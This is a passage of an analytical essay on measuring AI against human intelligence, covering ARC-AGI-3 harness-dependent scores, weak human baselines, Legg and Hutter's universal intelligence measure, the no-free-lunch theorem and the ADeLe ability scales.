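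Benchmark tasks often reflect the interests of a narrow group of people. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites an analysis of 20 question-answering benchmarks, several of which asked disproportionately about men and Western places. Elite Western institutions had created most of the popular ones. The paper also cites a review of 445 language model benchmarks, more than half of which used a contested definition of the ability they were meant to measure or did not define it at all. Without a definition, nobody can check whether the tasks are a fair sample of the ability, for people or for machines.

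### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 scores a system by how many moves it needs. If the human baseline for a level is *h* moves and the system takes *a*, its score for the level is

(h/a)²,

with a cap on the credit for beating the baseline. A system that takes 20 moves where the baseline is 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more than earlier ones, and levels that the system doesn't finish count as zero. Squaring makes the gap to people look larger than a simple ratio would, since a system that needed twice as many moves would then get 50%. ARC Prize chose the square to separate nearly human play from much less efficient play.

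When the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. In September, on the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the new model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software around a model that sets its tools and what it can remember.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
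| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, only what Astra wrote in its notes carried over from one request to the next. The Provider Adapter also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations so that Astra could build on earlier work. This made more difference than reasoning effort, as Astra did better on the Provider Adapter with effort set to "none" than on the Standard harness at maximum effort.

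ARC Prize has a sensible reason to keep the Standard harness, because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface. Mixing results across harnesses leads to bad comparisons. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* shows that a widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, took its two scores from different harnesses. On the same harness, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

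The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people. ARC Prize's human testers had no scratch pad, but they didn't forget their reasoning after each move. A person who had to play from their own notes, like the main character in the film *Memento*, would probably do worse too, and nobody would conclude that they were bad at puzzles. ARC Prize could reply that deciding what to remember is part of intelligence, and it does say that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. As in the dispute about counting, the answer depends on whether managing written notes is part of the ability, which would make 62.7% a fair score, or an auxiliary demand, which would make 99.9% closer to the truth.

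ARC Prize originally distrusted harnesses because people can build their own knowledge of the games into them. Before the launch it tested a harness from Duke University, which let a model run code to search its record of past moves. In a variant of a game called TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. In another game, BP35, it scored 0% both times. ARC Prize concluded that specially engineered harnesses don't carry over to new games and so are not a useful measure of progress towards AGI. That is a fair worry, but the same results show that 0% can mean two different things. In TR87 the model could succeed with help in using its history, while in BP35 nobody has shown that it could. (Human testers found BP35 harder as well. Two out of 14 solved it, against six out of 12 for TR87.)

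The rise in Astra's score is harder to attribute to human help with the games, because keeping a model's reasoning and compressing its conversations are general features that, according to TNW, any developer can use.

The comparison also depends on what is counted. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that the formula penalises moves but not computation, so a system can compute for any length of time before each move without lowering its score. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. Astra was therefore better than people at learning from few moves, but it cost much more per game.

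### Which people?

*ARC-AGI-3* reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, which means that at least two testers completed each game, not that an ordinary person would complete them all. For the 25 public games, the results in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 145 full completions in 342 attempts, or about 42%. ARC Prize considers the public games easier than the private ones it uses for official scores.

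The baseline for each level is the median number of moves among the people who completed it, so on the hardest levels it comes from the better players, and sometimes from very few of them. Only two people finished BP35, for instance, so only they could set the baseline for its last level. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player's move count on each level. It switched to the median because one lucky early choice could set an unreasonably tight standard, and the change raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

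A pseudonymous forum commenter, momom2, calls the contrast between 100% for people and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers picked the measure that would give this result. The commenter also objects that the score can't register superhuman performance. The accusation of p-hacking seems too harsh, because ARC Prize published its rules and the gap at launch was real. A typical tester who completed two games in five would still have been far ahead of a model that scored 0.5%. But the commenter is right that the two numbers are not alike, since the 100% is what about ten people could do between them, while the model's score depends on how efficiently one system played.

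The same selection makes Astra's result more impressive. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. In a statement on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize described this as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". "Parity" understates the result, since the typical human attempt failed, even on the easier public games.

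Human baselines can also be too low. Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, discusses a 2023 study that took 195 questions from a Reddit forum where physicians answer medical questions and put them to ChatGPT. Raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's answers to be good or very good, against 22% of the physicians'. This is good evidence about medical advice on Reddit but much weaker evidence about physicians, who may well write more carefully to their own patients than to strangers online.

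Problems with human baselines are common. In 2025, Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed the baselines used in AI evaluations. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, summarise the faults they found, which include small samples, samples of whoever was easy to recruit, people and models answering different sets of questions, and no estimate of the uncertainty in the human score. A small sample mostly makes a baseline imprecise. Recruiting whoever is easy to reach is worse, because a larger sample recruited the same way would have the same bias.

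Better reporting would help readers notice these faults. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI systems in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how they were recruited. It also asks developers to describe the testing conditions and any differences between the human and AI tests.

Some benchmarks presented as tests of human abilities have an answer key but no human baseline. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, gave 117 people questions from nine such tests, covering subjects such as irony, morality and social situations. On average, people agreed with the official answers 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether remarks are supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, which is slightly worse than guessing. For example, the answer key lists the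 remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as unsupportive, but people rated it 69 out of 100 for supportiveness on average.

A model that scored 90% on that test would far exceed the human average, but only at agreeing with whoever wrote the answers. Ying and colleagues picked benchmarks on subjective matters, so their figures don't apply to mathematics or chess. The designers of those benchmarks consulted too few people, so the remedy is to collect more human data.

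### Why keep the human yardstick?

François Chollet defended the use of humans as a reference in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the 2019 paper that introduced the first ARC test. He argued that a system is general only over some range of tasks, so anyone who wants to measure general intelligence has to choose a range. He favored the human range because it is the one people care about and the one researchers can test, by recruiting people to do the tasks. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills within that range, which is why ARC-AGI-3 counts moves on unfamiliar games.

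Chilson and Schwitzgebel would accept the first step, since they also hold that no being can achieve its goals in every environment. They object to treating human tasks as the standard for intelligence in general. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a test of human tasks can still measure, without bias, what share of human abilities a machine has, and that is mostly what employers and governments need to know. The test is biased when someone reports its result as a measure of every possible kind of intelligence.

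Desmond and Haslam's position also gives Chollet some unintended support. They call intelligence "primarily a synonym for humanness" and therefore regard the search for artificial general intelligence as misguided. But if the word means a bundle of human traits, then a test of those traits does measure intelligence. Measuring against humans distorts intelligence only if intelligence is something broader than those traits.

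Romero and colleagues also want to keep people as a reference, and they would replace the usual single human average with scales based on the world's population. They compare these to temperature scales, which also rest on familiar reference points. But the comparison doesn't show that a test works the same way for people and machines.

Chollet's argument supports only one of the three uses of people, which is to choose the tasks. Even someone who cares only about human tasks has no reason to let people keep their memory while taking it away from a machine, or to describe the physicians on one forum as "humans".

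The way a benchmark's tasks are chosen affects what its results show. ARC Prize describes the remaining gap between people and AI as a moving target, and makes a new benchmark when AI catches up with the old one. After Astra's result, it said it was not claiming the model was AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. It is now considering how to test open-ended innovation. Making new benchmarks like this is a reasonable way to look for things people can do and AI can't, but tasks found by searching for AI's weaknesses are not a fair sample of its abilities. As long as the search succeeds, the newest benchmark will show AI behind people, even if AI has improved a lot and already does many other tasks better than they do.

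## The view that one overall measure of intelligence still makes sense

Some researchers think it makes sense to compare AI with people overall, and a list of tasks that AI still fails doesn't settle that comparison. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warn that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity, defend this view in *Doesn’t intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that intelligence involves many skills, and that there may be no way to say which of two siblings is smarter if one writes better music and the other writes better novels. But they find it "a little silly" to insist that the siblings are equally smart if one is better at one thing and the other is better at two thousand.

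This is right for most ways of weighting the skills. If all the leads are the same size, the one skill would have to count for more than the other two thousand put together to reverse the order. But the number of skills alone is weak evidence, because it depends on how finely the skills are divided. For example, a pocket calculator is better than most people at two thousand different multiplications, which could be counted as two thousand skills or as one.

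Soares and Yudkowsky also argue that forecasting AI's impact doesn't require measuring the exact intelligence of ChatGPT, humans and fruit flies. It is enough, they say, to see that AI systems are getting better at an ever-wider range of skills and will eventually surpass people at some skills of immense practical importance.

This argument is stronger than the one about siblings, but it supports weighting skills for one purpose rather than measuring intelligence in general. A machine that was better than people at designing weapons, making money and winning arguments could change the world even if it was worse at two thousand other things, while a machine that was worse at those three and better at the rest might change very little. Forecasters therefore need to know which skills bring power and how good AI is at them.

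### Hitting small targets

Yudkowsky also suggests what a general scale might measure in *Measuring Optimization Power*, a 2008 blog post. He describes a powerful intelligence as one that will "steer reality into regions that are higher in your preference ordering". The more unlikely the outcomes it can bring about, the more powerful it is.

An agent's optimisation power depends on the share of all possible outcomes that it would rank at least as high as the one it achieved. An agent that achieves an outcome in the best thousandth has exerted about 10 bits of optimisation power (the base-2 logarithm of 1,000), and one that reaches the best millionth has exerted about 20. A Rubik's cube has about 43 quintillion positions and only one is solved, so solving it takes about 65 bits.

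A robot that can only solve Rubik's cubes also exerts 65 bits of optimisation power. Yudkowsky therefore reserves the word "intelligence" for optimisation across many domains, and he would divide that power by the resources the agent used. His account is attractive because it doesn't mention human skills, so it can apply to people, animals and machines.

The difficulty is in counting outcomes. The possible positions of a Rubik's cube are known, but there is no agreed list of the ways a year in business can go. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later post that compares several proposals, assumes a default probability for each outcome, such as its probability if the agent does nothing. The score then depends on the default. Suppose a manager keeps a company going for a year. The manager scores about 0.15 bits if 90% of such companies would have survived without any management, and about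 6.6 bits if only 1% would have.

Luck is another problem, because someone who wins a lottery at odds of one in 16 million has hit a 24-bit target without any skill. A measure of intelligence should therefore use an agent's expected results rather than a single outcome, and it still has to combine results from different domains.

### Universal intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) proposes a formula that does both. It starts by informally defining intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, a definition distilled from those of experts on human intelligence. Legg and Hutter illustrate the point about luck with a game in which a stranger lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. The player keeps a note only by answering "yes". By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player will be saying "yes" every time, but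 the stranger plans to shoot anyone who says "yes" to that one. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say "no" and survive, and Legg and Hutter don't want to count that as intelligence.

Their measure of the intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program could simulate.

The agent can be anything that receives observations and chooses actions, including a person pressing keys. The environment responds to each action with a new observation and a reward. In one example, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide gets a small reward each time it rests and nothing for climbing, but sliding down earns sixteen times the reward that resting would at that point. The agent will climb if it looks two steps ahead, but will stay at the bottom if it is short-sighted. V is the total reward the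 agent can expect in an environment, and Legg and Hutter only allow environments in which this total can't exceed 1.

There are infinitely many such environments, so giving them all the same positive weight would make the total weight infinite. Legg and Hutter instead give more weight to simpler environments, measuring simplicity by K, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short program can print it, while a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and one whose shortest program is 20 bits long has a weight of about a millionth.

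They justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Almost everyone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but 58 would count as wrong on an IQ test. If simple environments count for more, an agent that expects simple patterns will score higher on average.

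*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. That appeal seems doubtful, because a sensible preference for simple explanations does not by itself show that success matters less in a world that takes longer to describe. A realistic simulation of a hospital would presumably need a much longer program than noughts and crosses, but most people would rather have a machine that was good at running the hospital.

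The formula for Υ makes no reference to humans. An IQ score compares a person with other people, so it would be a strange measure for machines that might be far outside the human range. An agent's Υ doesn't depend on what other agents can do, and Legg and Hutter describe the measure as "in no way anthropocentric".

The measure gives plausible rankings of simple agents. An agent that acts at random scores low. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, also scores very low, because chess is only one environment and not among the simplest. A basic program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher than Deep Blue, because it can exploit some pattern in many environments. AIXI, a theoretical agent, scores highest. It considers every possible environment, weights each by its simplicity and by how well it fits the observations so far, and picks the action with the highest expected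 reward.

Legg and Hutter don't know how people would score on their measure. They expect a person to do well in extremely simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for information from human senses, and they wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms. If a fairly basic algorithm scored higher than people, some readers would conclude that people are less intelligent than they thought, but I suspect most would conclude that the formula measures something other than intelligence. If so, we still rely on human judgement to decide whether the measure is a good one, even though the formula doesn't mention humans.

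Nobody can calculate the exact scores, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a test. Mathematicians can define a random sequence even though no finite set of tests can prove that a sequence is random. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating Υ by testing agents in randomly generated environments. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge that turning the definition into a practical test isn't straightforward.

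An older, related test, José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, works in practice. It replaces K with a version that also counts a program's running time, which makes it computable. Test-takers have to give the next letter in sequences such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m). People have taken the C-Test with sensible results. But it tests only whether they can spot patterns, not whether they can act on them, and like an IQ test, it could give a high score to a machine that can do little else.

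### Changing the programming language

A more serious problem is that K depends on which reference machine the formula uses. A reference machine is an idealised computer that can run any program, and it plays the role of a programming language here. The shortest program for an environment may be short in one language and long in another.

Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a card game. Agent M gets the full reward of 1 in the maze and nothing in the card game, and agent C does the reverse. On the first reference machine, the maze takes 2 bits to describe and the card game takes 5. On the second, the maze takes 5 bits and the card game takes 2.

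| | First machine | Second machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight of the maze | 1/4 | 1/32 |
| Weight of the card game | 1/32 | 1/4 |
| Score of agent M | 0.25 | 0.03125 |
| Score of agent C | 0.03125 | 0.25 |

M is eight times as intelligent as C on the first machine but only one-eighth as intelligent on the second, although neither agent has changed.

A theorem limits how much the choice of reference machine matters. Any reference machine can run programs written for another if it also has a translator, so switching machines adds at most the length of the translator to K. A hundred-bit translator makes little difference to a K of millions of bits, but the formula uses 2^(−K) as the weight, so adding a hundred bits to K divides the weight by about 10³⁰.

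Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the reference machine can change the relative intelligence of two agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines as long as the reference machines were simple. Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved how large the effect could be in principle in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, and concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

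One of Leike and Hutter's proofs uses an environment in which one first action leads to "hell", where the reward is 0 forever, and any other leads to "heaven", where it is 1 forever. They make AIXI's first action the one that leads to hell. They then build a measure that gives this environment, for example, 99.9% of the weight and divides the rest among all the others. Under that measure AIXI, the most intelligent agent possible on its own reference machine, scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. They also show that for any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, some reference machine gives it a score as close to the maximum as they like.

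Dominance doesn't depend on the weights, but Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates any other when every computable environment counts. If two agents ever act differently, some environment leads up to the point where their actions differ, then rewards one choice forever and punishes the other. So for the full set of environments, the critic from the argument about arbitrary weights is right that there is always another goal at which the loser does better.

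These results rule out a ranking that needs no judgement about which environments matter. They are less worrying in practice, because nobody who wanted to measure intelligence would put 99.9% of the weight on a world where the first key press decides everything. Leike and Hutter call the reference machines behind their bad cases unnatural, but nobody has a good definition of "natural". Markus Müller tried to find one by looking at how easily universal machines simulate each other, but his method gave no answer. Requiring a short translator to and from some standard machine doesn't help either, because someone then has to pick the standard machine.

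So the formula doesn't remove the problem of weights, but it reduces many choices about skills to a single choice of machine. That would be a real gain if every simple machine produced the same ranking of people and today's AI systems. They might, but nobody has been able to check.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Some critics think mathematics rules out general intelligence. They cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Roughly, it states that if every possible problem counts equally, all problem-solving methods do equally well on average, so a method that does better than another on some problems must do worse on others.

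In a small prediction task, a program sees three binary digits and has to guess the fourth. There are 16 possible sequences of four digits. The rule "repeat the last digit" is right for eight of them, and the rule "switch digits" is right for the other eight. Any other fixed rule is also right for exactly eight, so if all 16 sequences count equally, no rule is better than any other.

Now suppose that constant sequences are common, so that 0000 and 1111 together get half the weight and the other 14 sequences share the rest equally. Although the rules haven't changed, repeating the last digit is now right 71% of the time and switching is right 29% of the time.

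The theorem leaves ranking possible, but shows that it requires an assumption about which worlds matter. Giving all worlds equal weight is also an assumption, and an odd one, because it describes a world in which experience is useless. After seeing three digits of a sequence, neither a person nor an AI could predict the fourth better than chance. Few people believe they live in such a world, because they have seen patterns such as the daily sunrise continue.

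Legg and Hutter give essentially this reply when they discuss the theorem. The theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because they don't give all environments equal weight. It is still useful against anyone who claims that a machine is more intelligent in every possible world, or that their own ranking rests on no assumptions.

### Are people general?

The theorem came up again in a public argument between two prominent AI researchers. In December 2025, Yann LeCun said on a podcast that there was "no such thing as general intelligence", as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. He gave the example of chess, which people play badly compared with computers because they don't have enough memory to search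 through all the possible moves.

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that, in practice, the no free lunch theorem means any finite system has to specialise to some extent. But he argued that brains are approximate Turing machines, so they could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

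The point about Turing machines does little to help rank minds. With unlimited time and memory, a laptop could also run any learning program, so in this sense it is as general as a person. People usually want to know how much a mind can learn with the time and memory it has. Hassabis's point about chess and aeroplanes is better evidence of that, because other animals also have brains but have not built aeroplanes.

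Both men can be right, because human abilities are very broad compared with those of other animals but very narrow compared with the set of all computable tasks. They also agreed more about the state of AI than their argument suggests. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported from Davos that Hassabis had called current systems "nowhere near" human-level AGI and that both men doubted large language models were the way to reach it. Hassabis has since said that he thinks AGI is possible within five years, according to The Decoder.

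In February, LeCun and three colleagues set out his side at greater length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They reply to Hassabis that people are neither universal nor general. Even if a brain is roughly a Turing machine, its memory, time and attention are limited, so it can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems". They say that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, is good at chess for a human but not objectively good.

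The example supports their claim that people are specialised, but it also ranks every human below the best computers on one ability. They reject the idea of general intelligence, but their paper still depends on several comparisons.

They judge Legg and Hutter's definition "Not Feasible" because no machine with finite resources could do well in every computable environment, and they cite the no-free-lunch theorem in support. This is a fair objection to universal intelligence as an engineering goal, but a poor one to using it as a measure. We can still use the Kelvin scale to compare the temperatures of two fridges, even though nothing can be cooled to absolute zero.

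Goldfeder and colleagues think AI should specialise, for much the same reason as Kelly. They say the AI that folds our proteins should not be the one that folds our laundry. But they allow that one system could do both well by sending each task to a specialised part of itself. Such a system might be better than people at both jobs, and its having separate parts would hardly matter to the comparison.

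In place of AGI, they propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system has it if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. The first half is close to dominance over people, except that the machine is allowed time to learn. They would measure progress by how quickly a system acquires new skills, rather than by an endless checklist of things it can already do.

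Measuring how fast a system adapts avoids some of the trouble with scales, because speed has proper units, but the result still depends on which tasks are chosen. Suppose one system learns a new language in an hour and learns to repair engines in a hundred, while another takes ten hours to learn each. The first is ten times as fast at one skill and ten times as slow at the other, so which of them adapts faster depends on how much languages and engines matter. Goldfeder and colleagues say that only tasks with "utility" count, so the ranking of these two systems depends on how utility is defined. They leave that definition to other work and consider it largely separate from their argument.

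## The view that AI and humans should be compared one ability at a time

If every overall score depends on someone's choice of weights, one response is to compare each ability separately. We can say that a machine is better than most people at recalling facts and worse at planning, without ranking them overall. Employers often compare people this way. An employer hiring a translator checks how well the candidates know French and doesn't need to decide which of them is smarter overall.

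Supporters of this view can agree with Chilson and Schwitzgebel that any single number for overall intelligence is arbitrary, and still rank people and machines on each ability. To do so, they need a list of abilities and, for each one, a scale that applies to both people and machines.

### Matching abilities to demands

A system that scores 80% on a mathematics benchmark may be almost certain to solve the easy questions and almost certain to fail the hard ones, rather than having an 80% chance on each. A benchmark with more hard questions would then give it a lower score. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, therefore begin by measuring how demanding each question is. They call their set of questions ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels".

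Their rubrics rate how much a question demands on each of 18 dimensions, from 0 (nothing) to 5 or more. Eleven of the dimensions are general capabilities, such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, and five are areas of knowledge. The other two are volume (how long a competent person would need) and atypicality (how unlikely the question is to have appeared elsewhere). In one well-known puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Working out where Sally will look for it may rate 4 for understanding other minds but 0 for quantitative reasoning.

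The language model GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of questions, its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people, but all five had co-written the paper and knew what they wanted the rubrics to capture.

The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models. For each model and dimension, they worked out how the success rate falls as the demand rises, and defined the model's ability as the demand level at which it gets half the questions right. To measure each dimension separately, they left out questions that made a higher demand on another dimension. In a preprint of the same title, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) give the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has an ability of 4.3 in the natural sciences and correctly answered 62% of the questions used for that estimate. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions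 would lower that percentage to below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3.

A profile can also explain a failure. Suppose a system has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a question demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0 of the same abilities. The system will probably fail, because the question demands level 4 of the second ability and the system has only level 2. Someone who compared only the averages would expect it to succeed, since the system's levels average 2.25 and the question's demands average 1.25.

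This helps settle some disputes about whether language models can reason. A small version of the model DeepSeek-R1 scored 90.5% on GSM8K but only 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH, though the designers of both benchmarks present them as tests of mathematical reasoning. The model's levels in the relevant kinds of reasoning are between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K question requires level 2 at most, while a typical hard OlymMATH question requires about level 4 and sometimes 5. The model can therefore reason, but only well enough for most GSM8K questions and not for most of the hard OlymMATH ones.

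Zhou and colleagues also found that no benchmark in their set measured exactly what its designers claimed. MedCalcBench, for example, is meant to test medical calculation, but its results depended on whether a model could find the relevant details in the text.

The main evidence for the 18 dimensions is that they help predict which questions a model will get right. For each model, the researchers trained a simple statistical program to estimate the model's chance of success on a question, using only the question's demand levels and how hard its answer is to guess. They scored the program, in effect, by taking one question the model got right and one it got wrong, and checking which had the higher estimate. Random guessing would be correct half the time. On average, with more weight on the stronger models, ADeLe's programs picked correctly 84% of the time on familiar tasks, 81% on new tasks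 and 75% on entirely new benchmarks. (Statisticians call this measure the AUROC and write 84% as 0.84.) A language model trained on the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks, but its score fell to 79% on new tasks and dropped much more than ADeLe's on new benchmarks.

These results are good, and far better than a benchmark average could give, because an average assigns every question the same chance of being answered correctly. But using AI for a new job is usually like facing a new benchmark, where the predictions rank the wrong question higher a quarter of the time. All the questions were also in text and had definite answers, so the method may do worse on long projects.

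The results also do not show that these 18 dimensions are the right ones. The preprint reported that six of them predict about as well as the full set, while the later paper says that no subset or rival list predicts nearly as well. The ADeLe Team's *ADeLe: Why It Matters and Why the AI Community Should Adopt It* calls the initial choice of list "not that relevant" as long as researchers then test which dimensions predict performance. That seems right for prediction, but the choice matters more for ranking people and machines, because a machine could be above people on every ability in one list and below them on some ability in another, even if both lists predict equally well.

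ADeLe also needs harder questions. Very few of its questions are at level 5 or above, but some of the models' estimated abilities are higher than that. To get these estimates, the ADeLe Team assumed that every model would fail completely at level 20, and gave this assumption half the weight when fitting the curves. The strongest model in the study was OpenAI's o1, and the team acknowledges that much more powerful models have come out since. If a current system came out at level 7, that number would depend heavily on the assumption about level 20.

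### How many people could do it?

All 15 profiles belong to language models, so they don't yet compare machines with people. But a rule of thumb links the levels to people. A question is at level 2 if a random group of 100 people would almost always include someone who could solve it, at level 3 if it would take 1,000 people, and so on. Zhou and colleagues left it to later work to check whether their levels fit this rule.

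Romero and colleagues, several of whom also worked on ADeLe, have attempted it. They define the level L of a question by the share p of the world's population who would answer it correctly:

L = −log_B(p).

The base B sets how much rarer success becomes with each level. With B = 10, a question everyone can answer is at level 0, one that 10% of people can answer is at level 1, one that 1% can answer is at level 2, and one that 0.1% can answer is at level 3.

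This resembles Yudkowsky's way of counting bits, but it counts people instead of possible outcomes. That is an advantage, because there is a definite number of people and no agreed list of outcomes. It also means that the scale has a maximum. With B = 10, a question that only one person in 8 billion can answer is at level 9.9, and a question that nobody can answer has no level, even if a machine can answer it.

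A level doesn't correspond to a particular person either. Suppose there are 100 questions on obscure subjects, each of which 1% of people can answer. A machine that gets half of them right is at level 2, whether or not the same people can answer every question. If the same experts can answer all of them, the machine is worse than those experts. If each question has its own experts, which is more likely when the questions test knowledge, hardly anyone can answer more than a few, and the machine does better than everybody.

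Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so the researchers had to estimate p. They began with published results from five sources, including the international school tests PISA and TIMSS, a public set of reasoning puzzles called ICAR, and a British study of people aged 40 to 69. They then used language models to adjust these results for the rest of the world. For example, 19% of the 15-year-olds in PISA could work out a man's walking speed from the length of his steps and a formula. The researchers gave a model the question, this percentage and a description of the students, and used it to estimate what share of all people would get the question right, considering factors such as age, schooling, forgetting and health. An estimate of 5% would put the question at level 1.3, compared with 0.7 based on the students' own success rate.

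The researchers checked the method on cases where they already knew the answer. They gave a language model the results of one group, such as women or people from one country, and had it predict the results of everyone who took the test. The average error was 3 to 4 percentage points on ICAR, depending on the model, and 12 to 16 points on TIMSS.

The simplest alternative to using language models is to make no adjustment and assume that everyone did as well as the group. On ICAR, this gives an average error of 6.8 points, which the language models cut by a third to a half. On TIMSS, it gives an average error of 12.9 points. Two of the five language models had slightly smaller errors than that and three had larger ones, and all five were worse at ranking the questions by difficulty. So for TIMSS, the researchers would have done about as well or better without the language models.

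The errors on TIMSS also differed between groups of countries. The correlation between predicted and actual results was about 0.59 for a cluster of mainly Western and English-speaking countries, but 0.02 for another cluster that included Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues take this as a sign that the method gets systematically less reliable with cultural distance. This is a problem for estimates for the world's population, most of whom don't live in Western or English-speaking countries.

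Even the good result on ICAR is only partly reassuring, because predicting a whole sample from part of it is much easier than predicting humanity from a sample of mostly students and Americans. The language models' estimates for the world on the ICAR questions differed from the sample's results by an average of 17 points for DeepSeek v3.1 and 34 for Grok 3, so the two sets of estimates must have differed from each other by roughly 17 points or more on average. At least one set was therefore badly wrong, but it isn't known which.

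### Why one step means different things

The researchers used estimates of p to work out how much harder each ADeLe level is for people. The values of B vary a great deal across dimensions. If the rule of thumb were right, B would be 10 for every dimension, because each step up would cut the share of people who succeed to a tenth.

| Dimension | Fitted base B | Going up two levels divides the share who succeed by about |
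| --- | --- | --- |
| Volume | 32 | 1,000 |
| Attention | 17 | 300 |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | 45 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 26 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.7 | 3 |
| Comprehension | 1.6 | 2.6 |

One step in volume therefore makes as much difference as more than seven steps in comprehension. The steps differ in size because the rubrics describe the levels in words, and going from "intermediate" to "high" can be a larger jump in one ability than in another. A system at level 3 in volume and level 4 in comprehension looks better at comprehension, but compared with people it may well be better at volume. After putting the dimensions on a common scale, Romero and colleagues conclude that current AI is stronger in knowledge, relative to people, than in other abilities.

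The exact bases are much less reliable than the general point. Each comes from a line fitted to at most five averages, which depend on the language models' estimates of p. Questions rated as demanding more understanding of other minds even came out as easier, probably because there were too few of them. The low figure for comprehension might mean that the rubric's upper levels aren't much harder for people, or only that these tests contain few very difficult texts.

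### Measuring with feet

Romero and colleagues argue that we can build a scale from people's results and then measure people with it, although this may seem circular. They point out that we could choose the average human foot as a unit of length and use it to measure people's feet, and then other objects.

This is a good answer about units, but the order of questions on this scale depends on what people find hard, whereas objects have the same order of length in any unit. If humans found long division easy and recognising faces hard, the two tasks would swap places, even though the tasks themselves hadn't changed. A machine that found different things difficult might pass at level 4 and fail at level 1, and then it wouldn't have a level in any useful sense. The scale works for machines only if they find roughly the same questions hard as people do.

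The method may be circular in another way, because language models rate the demands of the questions, estimate how the world's population would do on them, and then take the test. If the models misjudge what people find hard in the same way, the error will affect the scale and may go unnoticed. Human raters have checked a sample of the demand levels, but nobody has checked the performance estimates against results from a sample of the world's population.

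Romero and colleagues point out that "human level" is easier for AI to reach when the reference population is the whole world, which includes babies and people with cognitive decline, than when it is healthy, educated adults. They add that the population only sets the scale, and that researchers can then place any group on it.

### Checking AI against a list of human abilities

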